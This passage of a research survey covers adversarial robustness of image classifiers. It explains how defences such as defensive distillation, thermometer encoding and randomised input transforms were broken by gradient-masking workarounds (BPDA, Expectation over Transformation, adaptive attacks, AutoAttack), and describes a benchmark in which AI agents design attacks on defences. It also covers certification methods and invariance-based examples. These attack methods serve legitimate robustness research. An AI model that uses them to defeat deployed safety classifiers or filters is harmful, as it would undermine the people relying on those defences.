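The same weakness appears when researchers edit a model's weights to insert a new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes an edit that made models give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Models edited with the negated sentence instead still completed the positive one with "English", so the edits had linked her name to the word without storing the fact that connects them.

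Yoon and colleagues used their findings to design a new training loss. Niu and Bansal had always required the same small margin between the original and the negated message, but the new loss requires a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer. Training with it made repeated answers less common and damaged the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

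## From 2018: attacks and proofs as measures of robustness

When Welbl and colleagues found no altered version of a question that fooled BERT, the result counted in the model's favour, although a version outside their search might have fooled it. Similarly, a failed attack on an image network doesn't rule out a successful one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

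If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 300 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a better attack fools it on 200 more, the upper limit drops to 40%, though the network has not changed. A proof gives a lower limit. If someone proves that no permitted change alters the network's correct answer on 350 of the images, robust accuracy is at least 35%, so the true figure lies between 35% and 40%. Proofs are much harder to obtain, so most published figures come from attacks, and many of those figures turned out to be far too high.

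### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising defences of 2016, reducing the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood FGSM.

The method changes the last step of a network, the softmax, which turns the raw class scores (called logits) into probabilities. It divides each logit zᵢ by a constant T, the temperature:

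softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use it to relabel the training images with probabilities. A handwritten 7 might become "80% seven, 20% one".
3. Train another network of the same design on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when the new network is in use.

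The softer labels were meant to prevent the network from fitting its training images too closely. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the good results came from larger logits instead. Training divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times as large. The absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average after ordinary training and 482 after distillation.

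At a temperature of 1, such large logits produce extreme probabilities. If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than another's, the other class gets a probability of roughly exp(−5), or 0.7%. If it is 500 higher, the probability is exp(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. This is a case of gradient masking, because the adversarial examples still exist.

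Carlini and Wagner had first broken defensive distillation with a small fix to an existing attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes. The attack then made the network give the wrong answer they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their later attack avoids the softmax altogether. For a target class t, it solves

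minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ, −κ ),

where Z gives the logits. With κ = 0, the right-hand term reaches zero as soon as the target class has the highest logit, and from then on the attack only tries to make the change smaller. A search over c finds the best balance between the two terms. This attack succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. The average change it needed on MNIST had an ℓ2 length of 1.76 for an ordinary network and 2.2 for a distilled one, so the defence did have a small effect.

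A positive κ makes the attack continue until the network is confident in the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner used this setting to make adversarial examples against an ordinary network and found that they also fooled the distilled one. An attacker could therefore break the defence without using the distilled network's gradients.

### Three kinds of masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues next examined all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The researchers distinguished three kinds and developed an attack for each.

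| Gradient | Typical cause | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered (missing or wrong) | A step such as rounding, which has no useful slope | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient |
| Stochastic (different each time) | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long loop of calculations before classification | Search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

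The attack on shattered gradients is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the network with the rounding in place, but calculates the gradient as if rounding left values unchanged. If this gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would help the attack, the attacker raises the value in small steps. Once the value passes 0.45, the defence rounds it to 0.5, and the network receives a different image.

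One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The training had used a weak attack, and the network had learned to resist only that attack.

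Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and added a random border. Its designers reported an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack and considered it computationally impossible to attack the whole range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues sampled the choices and averaged the gradients, a method called Expectation over Transformation. This reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten out of ten trials.

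They broke six of the seven defences completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. They could not reduce the accuracy of the other two defences they tested below what was claimed. Both used adversarial training, and one of them, the MIT group's PGD method, kept an accuracy of 47%.

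Researchers can often detect masking before they know how to defeat it. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
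- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

Each of these signs suggests that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. With no limit on the size of the change, for instance, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so if the attack still fails, the attack must be flawed. One of the signs had already appeared in thermometer encoding's own published results, where examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack. The list is not complete, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak.

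### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

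Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened every one using existing techniques. Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defence.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, deliberately masks gradients by keeping only the largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the network's scores jump and the gradient at any one point is useless. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the average slope around each image, estimated from 20,000 random perturbations, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

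Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and checking whether the logits changed in an unusual way. This catches standard attacks easily. PGD drives the network to abnormally high confidence in the wrong class, while attacks that minimise the change stop so close to the boundary between classes that noise pushes the image back across it. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector's designers said it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, but it caught 17% of these. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

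The most instructive case may be a defence whose designers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. It used one adversarially trained detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising all the scores together, which leaves the answer the same. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, lower than that of ordinary PGD training.

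Such mistakes are hard to rule out with a checklist. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They conclude that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool can replace this work.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) saw the same problem but wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

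Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. This avoids a common error, where a badly chosen step size makes a network look robust.

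One version maximises cross-entropy, which fails when the logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the top three logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct class is highest, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

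Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it, which sometimes works when raising a loss does not. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed against a network whose gradients are useless. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help.

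The table shows the accuracy of four networks under each attack. One of the networks comes from Pang and colleagues, who proposed a different training loss in 2020.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT network, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
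| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| MIT network, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Pang and colleagues' network would have seemed the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time if tested with cross-entropy alone, but it had no robustness. Square Attack worked best against k-winners-take-all, on which FAB had no effect. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks on the MIT group's MNIST network, although it is the only one that doesn't use the gradient. Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a sign of gradient masking. The likely cause is the network's first-layer filters, which have zero gradient for dark pixels.

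Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks whose output is not random. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the network's original paper had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 points. For 13 networks, the accuracy was more than ten points below the reported figure. The MIT group's CIFAR-10 network lost only three points. The most robust networks in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training.

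AutoAttack is a minimum test, according to its designers. It reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.5%, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reduced the accuracy of another version of the same defence to almost zero. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, the public ranking from Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack at one fixed budget for each norm and dataset. To keep the results reliable, it restricts which defences may enter. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, its output must not be random, and it must not run an optimisation loop to classify an image. These rules roughly match the three kinds of masked gradient. They exclude some defences that might work, but they make a standard attack less likely to fail badly. If someone finds a stronger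 attack on a listed network, the ranking can use the lower accuracy measured under that attack.

### Robustness curves

A ranking at one budget ε can mislead even when every score is correct. Suppose networks A and B both classify the same five images correctly. The smallest changes that fool A on these images have ℓ2 lengths of 0.52, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. For B, they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. At ε = 0.5, A is robust on all five images and B on three. At ε = 0.85, A is robust on none and B is still robust on three.

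Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore measure the whole robustness curve

ρ(ε) = the share of test images for which d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is the length of the smallest successful change that any of their attacks finds. An attack that looks for the smallest change gives one distance per image, and these distances are enough to draw the curve for every ε.

They tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. When they ranked the CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places as the budget changed. On ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes had an accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for another trained against three norms at once, but the second network was more accurate at larger budgets.

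Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under each curve, so they don't have to choose an ε. They divide this area by that of a hypothetical network that matches the best tested defence on each image. On this measure, the network trained against three norms scores 60.4% and the other scores 59.5%.

The instability arises partly because their CIFAR-10 group mixes networks trained against four different norms, and because any ranking at very small budgets is close to a ranking by clean accuracy. For the ℓ∞ norm, they saw only one pair of defences change order beyond the usual budget, on ImageNet. A single ε therefore seems less misleading for networks trained and tested with the ℓ∞ norm than for a mixed group under ℓ2. The full curve is still more useful than either accuracy at a single ε or the area under the curve. Good accuracy at large changes increases the area, but doesn't help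 someone who cares only about small changes.

The researchers also built new sets of attacks to draw these curves. At the usual budgets, their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences kept for testing under ℓ2, where it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average, but on only 5 of the 13 under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that all of the attacks rely on gradients, so the curves can be badly wrong for a defence that masks its gradients.

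### AI agents that test defences

Designing an attack for each new defence takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can design these attacks. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that fool the defence. The result is easy to score by counting how many of the altered images the defence gets wrong.

Finding defences to attack was difficult. The researchers began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They also added 24 defences from a self-study course. These defences use the same kinds of ideas but have clean, simple code.

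An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Giving the agents a paper that explained how to break a defence did not significantly help, so a lack of ideas was probably not the main obstacle. The gap between the two sets suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with messy research code. These models date from early 2025 or before. Current agents are far better at long programming tasks and would probably do much better.

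The project also tests the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Their argument is convincing for a fixed tool like AutoAttack, since a designer can always build a defence that defeats it. It applies less clearly to an agent that reads about a new defence and writes a new attack, as the human experts did. Tramèr also helped create the benchmark, and he and his co-authors describe the task as hard but not intractable. Even if an agent broke every weak defence it was tested on, its failure against another defence could mean either that the defence is robust or that the agent missed something, as with a human expert.

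### Interval bounds

A certificate removes this doubt for a given image and budget. The simplest method is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take.

Suppose a layer calculates z = Wx + b, and each input lies within r of a central value c. The output then lies within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to both ends of this interval gives the interval for the ReLU's output.

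Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. It calculates

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and h₁ and h₂ are the scores of the correct class and a wrong one.

1. The inputs can range over [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5].
2. The central value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.6. It can move by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.9].
3. The central value of x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −0.1. It can move by 0.2, which gives [−0.3, 0.1]. After the ReLU, h₂ lies in [0, 0.1].
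4. The correct score is therefore ahead by at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. No permitted change can alter the answer.

With a budget of 0.15, h₁ lies in [0.15, 1.05] and h₂ in [0, 0.2]. The guaranteed lead is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the proof fails. No attack would succeed either, because the true smallest lead is 0.15. It occurs at x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.55, where h₁ is lowest but h₂ is 0 rather than its maximum of 0.2. Interval bounds combine the worst value of each unit even when no single input can produce them all.

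This slack multiplies with depth. If each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, its interval is ten times as wide as theirs. If we ignore the effect of the ReLUs, five such layers widen the intervals 100,000-fold, which makes the bounds useless. During training, researchers therefore replace the loss on the original image with the loss for the worst scores that the intervals allow, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. This resembles adversarial training, but it uses an overestimate of the worst loss instead of the underestimate that PGD gives.

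### Randomised smoothing

Intervals have to pass through every layer, so they suit small networks best. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies them, and outputs the most common answer. The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value.

Suppose the network gives the same answer for a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common answer cannot change unless the attacker alters the image by an ℓ2 length of at least

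R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the old cloud overlaps the new one. The worst possible network is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, after a change of length r the original answer keeps a share of at least

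Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves a share of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. This lower bound falls to 50% at a length of 0.64, where another answer could replace the original.

The theorem makes no assumption about the network's design, but it covers only the vote over noisy copies, not the network's answer to a single image. It also requires the true value of p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. Instead, a program classifies a large sample of noisy copies to get a cautious lower estimate of p, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

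The sample size limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is only about 1.9. More noise would increase the radius, but σ = 0.5 is already half the range of pixel values, and the network has to recognise the object through the noise.

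An ℓ2 radius also gives little protection against changes to every pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about three steps out of 255 in all 3,072 values. Covering the usual eight steps requires a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the network would then have to give the same answer for 99.975% of noisy copies. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.64 covers less than half a step in each.

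### Proved and measured accuracy compared

Attacks and proofs can give very similar estimates of a network's robustness. Croce and Hein tested MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, including one trained to make certificates possible. Its designers proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any perturbation within that budget. Their own attack had put its accuracy at 96.38%, which left 306 of the 10,000 images undecided. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 93.96%, leaving only 64 undecided.

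This network was also the most robust of the nine MNIST networks under attack, ahead of the MIT group's network at 88.5%. Training for a proof had therefore not reduced its measured robustness, and its clean accuracy was still 98.38%.

Robustness is much harder to prove for classifiers of photographs. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that randomised smoothing takes a great deal of computation and that its certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. Robustness rankings of image classifiers therefore still rely on attacks.

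A certificate also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. On MNIST, a perturbation budget of 0.3 is large enough to turn some digits into others, and a certified network can be provably wrong on those altered images because it keeps its original answer.

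## From 2018: robust image classifiers that overlook real changes

Language researchers tested for over-stability, where a model keeps its answer even though the meaning of the input has changed, by negating sentences and swapping names. Image researchers took up the problem in 2018, first in ordinary networks and then in networks trained to be robust, where it was often worse.

### Different pictures with identical outputs

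Most classifiers discard information at every layer, which makes it hard to work out which other images would produce the same output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by building a network F that discards nothing. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and can recover the image from that list. The first few numbers, z_s, are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n.

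To change a picture without changing the output, they ran images A and B through the network, combined the scores from A with the ignored numbers from B, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).

The new image x* looks like B, yet the network gives it exactly the same scores as A for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the standard network ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, another standard network. ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards, had the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this by using gradient steps to alter images until their scores closely matched those of an unrelated picture.

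With no limit on the size of the change, x* counts as an example of both failures. It looks completely different from A but gets the same answer, which is over-stability, and it looks much like B but gets a different answer, which is over-sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues later noted that unlimited changes also make the attack trivial. If a network misclassifies one ordinary 3 as an 8, an attacker can replace any 8 with that 3 without altering the network's answer.

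### The case against cross-entropy

A classifier can score perfectly on test data while ignoring something essential. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. Suppose the spheres have radii 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions. A classifier could measure the length of the first 99 coordinates and answer "outer" if it exceeds 5.5. It would almost never be wrong on random points, because one coordinate usually contributes only about a hundredth of the squared length. But an attacker could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the last coordinate, and the classifier would still answer "inner".

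Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. They make the argument with mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. Because their network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information z_n adds about the label once the scores are known. Cross-entropy training increases only I(y; z_s). Once the scores predict the label well, the loss is close to zero, and moving more evidence about the class out of z_n would barely reduce it. To see how much evidence remained there, the researchers trained a separate classifier on z_n for MNIST. It misclassified 0.34% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

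Their alternative, independence cross-entropy, trains the network against this second classifier, D:

minimise over θ, maximise over D:  −log p(y | z_s) + log D(y | z_n).

D is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, z_n, while the network is trained to remove label information from them. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. On MNIST the test error was almost unchanged at 0.38%, while the error of a classifier trained on z_n rose to 27.7%. Replacing z_n now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

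The separation was still far from complete. The theorem behind the method assumes that z_n contains no information about the label, but an error rate of 27.7% means the classifier was right 72.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

In another test, the researchers added a pixel to each training image, with its position revealing the digit, then left the pixel out of the test images. With ordinary cross-entropy, their network got 57.1% of the test digits wrong. The new loss reduced this to 34.7%. When a background texture revealed the digit in training but was paired with digits at random in the test, the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The loss therefore made the network use more of the evidence, but the network still relied heavily on the shortcut. The method also needs an invertible network.

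### Why no single budget is right

Tramèr and colleagues brought back the perturbation budget, ε, which separates the two failures. They call over-sensitive errors within the budget "sensitivity-based adversarial examples" and over-stable errors "invariance-based adversarial examples." If every change within the budget preserved the true label, invariance-based examples could exist only beyond it.

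They call a distance aligned with human judgement if, starting from any image, every image of the same class is closer than every image of another class. Pixel norms are not aligned. Suppose that, starting from a handwritten 3, the closest image people would call a 5 is at a distance of 0.4, and a 3 in a different style is at 0.6. Training with a budget of 0.3 does not cover the restyled 3, so the network may misread it. A budget of 0.6 covers it, but also teaches the network to call the 5 a 3.

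The two kinds of robustness are logically compatible, since a perfect classifier would label both images correctly. The trade-off comes from the training objective, because no value of ε trains a classifier to label both correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned distance, which would avoid the trade-off, is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could keep one labelled image of each class and give every new image the label of the closest one. This label would always be correct, because images of the same class are always closer to each other than to images of other classes. Conversely, one could turn a perfect classifier into an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

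The proof leaves room for distances that are merely better than pixel norms. These could make the conflict less frequent without removing it.

### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, which was then the only dataset on which researchers considered robustness nearly solved, according to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier version of the work. They took 100 test digits and changed each one as follows:

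1. Collect training images of other digits, and rotate, shift, shear or resize them slightly, which leaves their labels unchanged.
2. Find one that closely matches the original digit.
3. Move the original towards it, staying within the budget.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers blended the two images until they used up the budget. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only those needed to make a convincing new digit. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

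Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. The table shows how often this happened, and how often two networks assigned the new label. One network was trained normally, and the other was trained using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Change | People agreed on a new label | Ordinary network gave that label | PGD-trained network gave that label |
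|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The PGD-trained network did worse in every row, although only the middle row matches the budget it was trained for. The percentages for ε = 0.3 come from only about 20 images. Both networks did better at 0.4 than at 0.3, because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's answer.

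To see whether training caused the difference, the researchers trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people. Over-stability also extended to changes larger than the training budget, although robustness did not, as the MIT group had found. Networks trained with a budget of 0.2 were more over-stable than an ordinary network on changes of 0.3 and 0.4.

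One of the networks was certified: its designers had proved that it gave the original label for at least 87% of the test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples with changes up to that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 60% of the time (63% in the detailed results).

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. At ε = 0.4, people gave 88% of these a new label, and the network's labels matched theirs on only 12%.

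A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these scores, since people gave a different label to 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof still holds, because it concerns only the original label. The 12% comes from images that a person designed to change the label, so it doesn't estimate the network's accuracy on typical changes of that size.

### Data augmentation and training on both kinds of example

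A network can be too robust and still do well on MNIST because the digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and images halfway between two digits are rare. Features that have little to do with a digit's identity can also predict it well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify the 8s and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues built a small model of this. One feature, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in, say, 95% of the data. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 cannot flip the sign of x₂, so a classifier that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of 95% by the usual measure. But the attacker can flip the sign of x₁, which changes the true class while the classifier's answer stays the same.

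The researchers suggest data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. If designers know a feature should not matter, they can vary it at random during training so the network cannot rely on it. In the small model, randomising x₂ would force the classifier to use x₁. On MNIST, the researchers rotated and shifted the digits before each PGD attack. This made robustness to large ε harder to achieve, as it should be when some of the attacked digits really have changed class. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large ε still did worse than an ordinary network.

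In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained an MNIST network directly on digits altered so that their correct class changed. They generated the images with Tramèr and colleagues' program, but its labels were often wrong because many of the altered digits did not look to people like the intended new digit. An ordinary network retrained with those labels classified only 7.9% of unaltered digits correctly. Ten people therefore relabelled 500 images for the main experiment.

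| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on digits changed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD examples, then class-changing examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together gave the best compromise but did not remove the trade-off. The network scored 9.9 points lower under PGD than with PGD training alone, and 13.1 points higher on the digits changed by hand. Each of these tests used only 100 images, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

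### From digits to photographs

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so this over-stability might not matter for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues reply that the trade-off will appear once networks become robust to larger changes. They cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

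In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that changes to CIFAR-10 images were invisible at the standard budget of 8/255. At 16/255, some images looked partly like another class, such as a frog that began to resemble a deer, and at 32/255 many changed class entirely. Low-contrast images changed class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. PGD training at 16/255 still requires the network to label the deer-like frog "frog", and it reduced clean accuracy to 64.9%, compared with 81.1% for training at 8/255.

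Their own method alternates between two kinds of training example once the changes grow large. In one kind, the attack must keep the picture similar to the original, as judged by a learned measure of visual similarity, and the network must keep its answer. In the other, the attack has no such restriction, and the network may partly change its answer. A large network trained this way reached 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the leading earlier method. Under gradient-free attacks at 16/255, it reached 35.3%, compared with 30.9%. Accuracy on unchanged images was about the same for both methods. However, the method uses the network's own predictions in place of human labels for the changed images, and the researchers did not test whether the trained network agreed with people.

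For much larger changes, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for a path from one photograph to another along which the network's answer never changes. At each step, Δ is the remaining difference from the target photograph, and g is the gradient of the loss for the original class. Their program moves the image by

η(Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²)g),

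where η sets the step size. The subtraction removes the part of the move that would change the loss, and a small correction then restores any lost confidence. Starting from a goose and heading for a Scottish terrier, the program ended with an image that was clearly a dog, which a ResNet-50 still confidently labelled "goose".

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between these final images and the target photographs was only about two steps out of 255 per pixel value. The same image is therefore also a slightly altered photograph of a dog that the network misclassifies. Jacobsen and colleagues had already described this double role. The new finding is that the network also stayed confident along the straight line between the goose and the altered dog.

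The researchers blended each starting image with pairs of final images and measured the network's average confidence in the starting class. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The final images for the robust DeiT-S also showed traces of the starting picture. A blend of a goose and two other pictures has no obvious correct label, so high confidence in "goose" is not always a mistake.

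### Images on which robust models disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked people to label the images, which none of these other studies of photographs had done. The study covered four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

Instead of altering photographs, the researchers searched for new pictures that split the models. They chose two models and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

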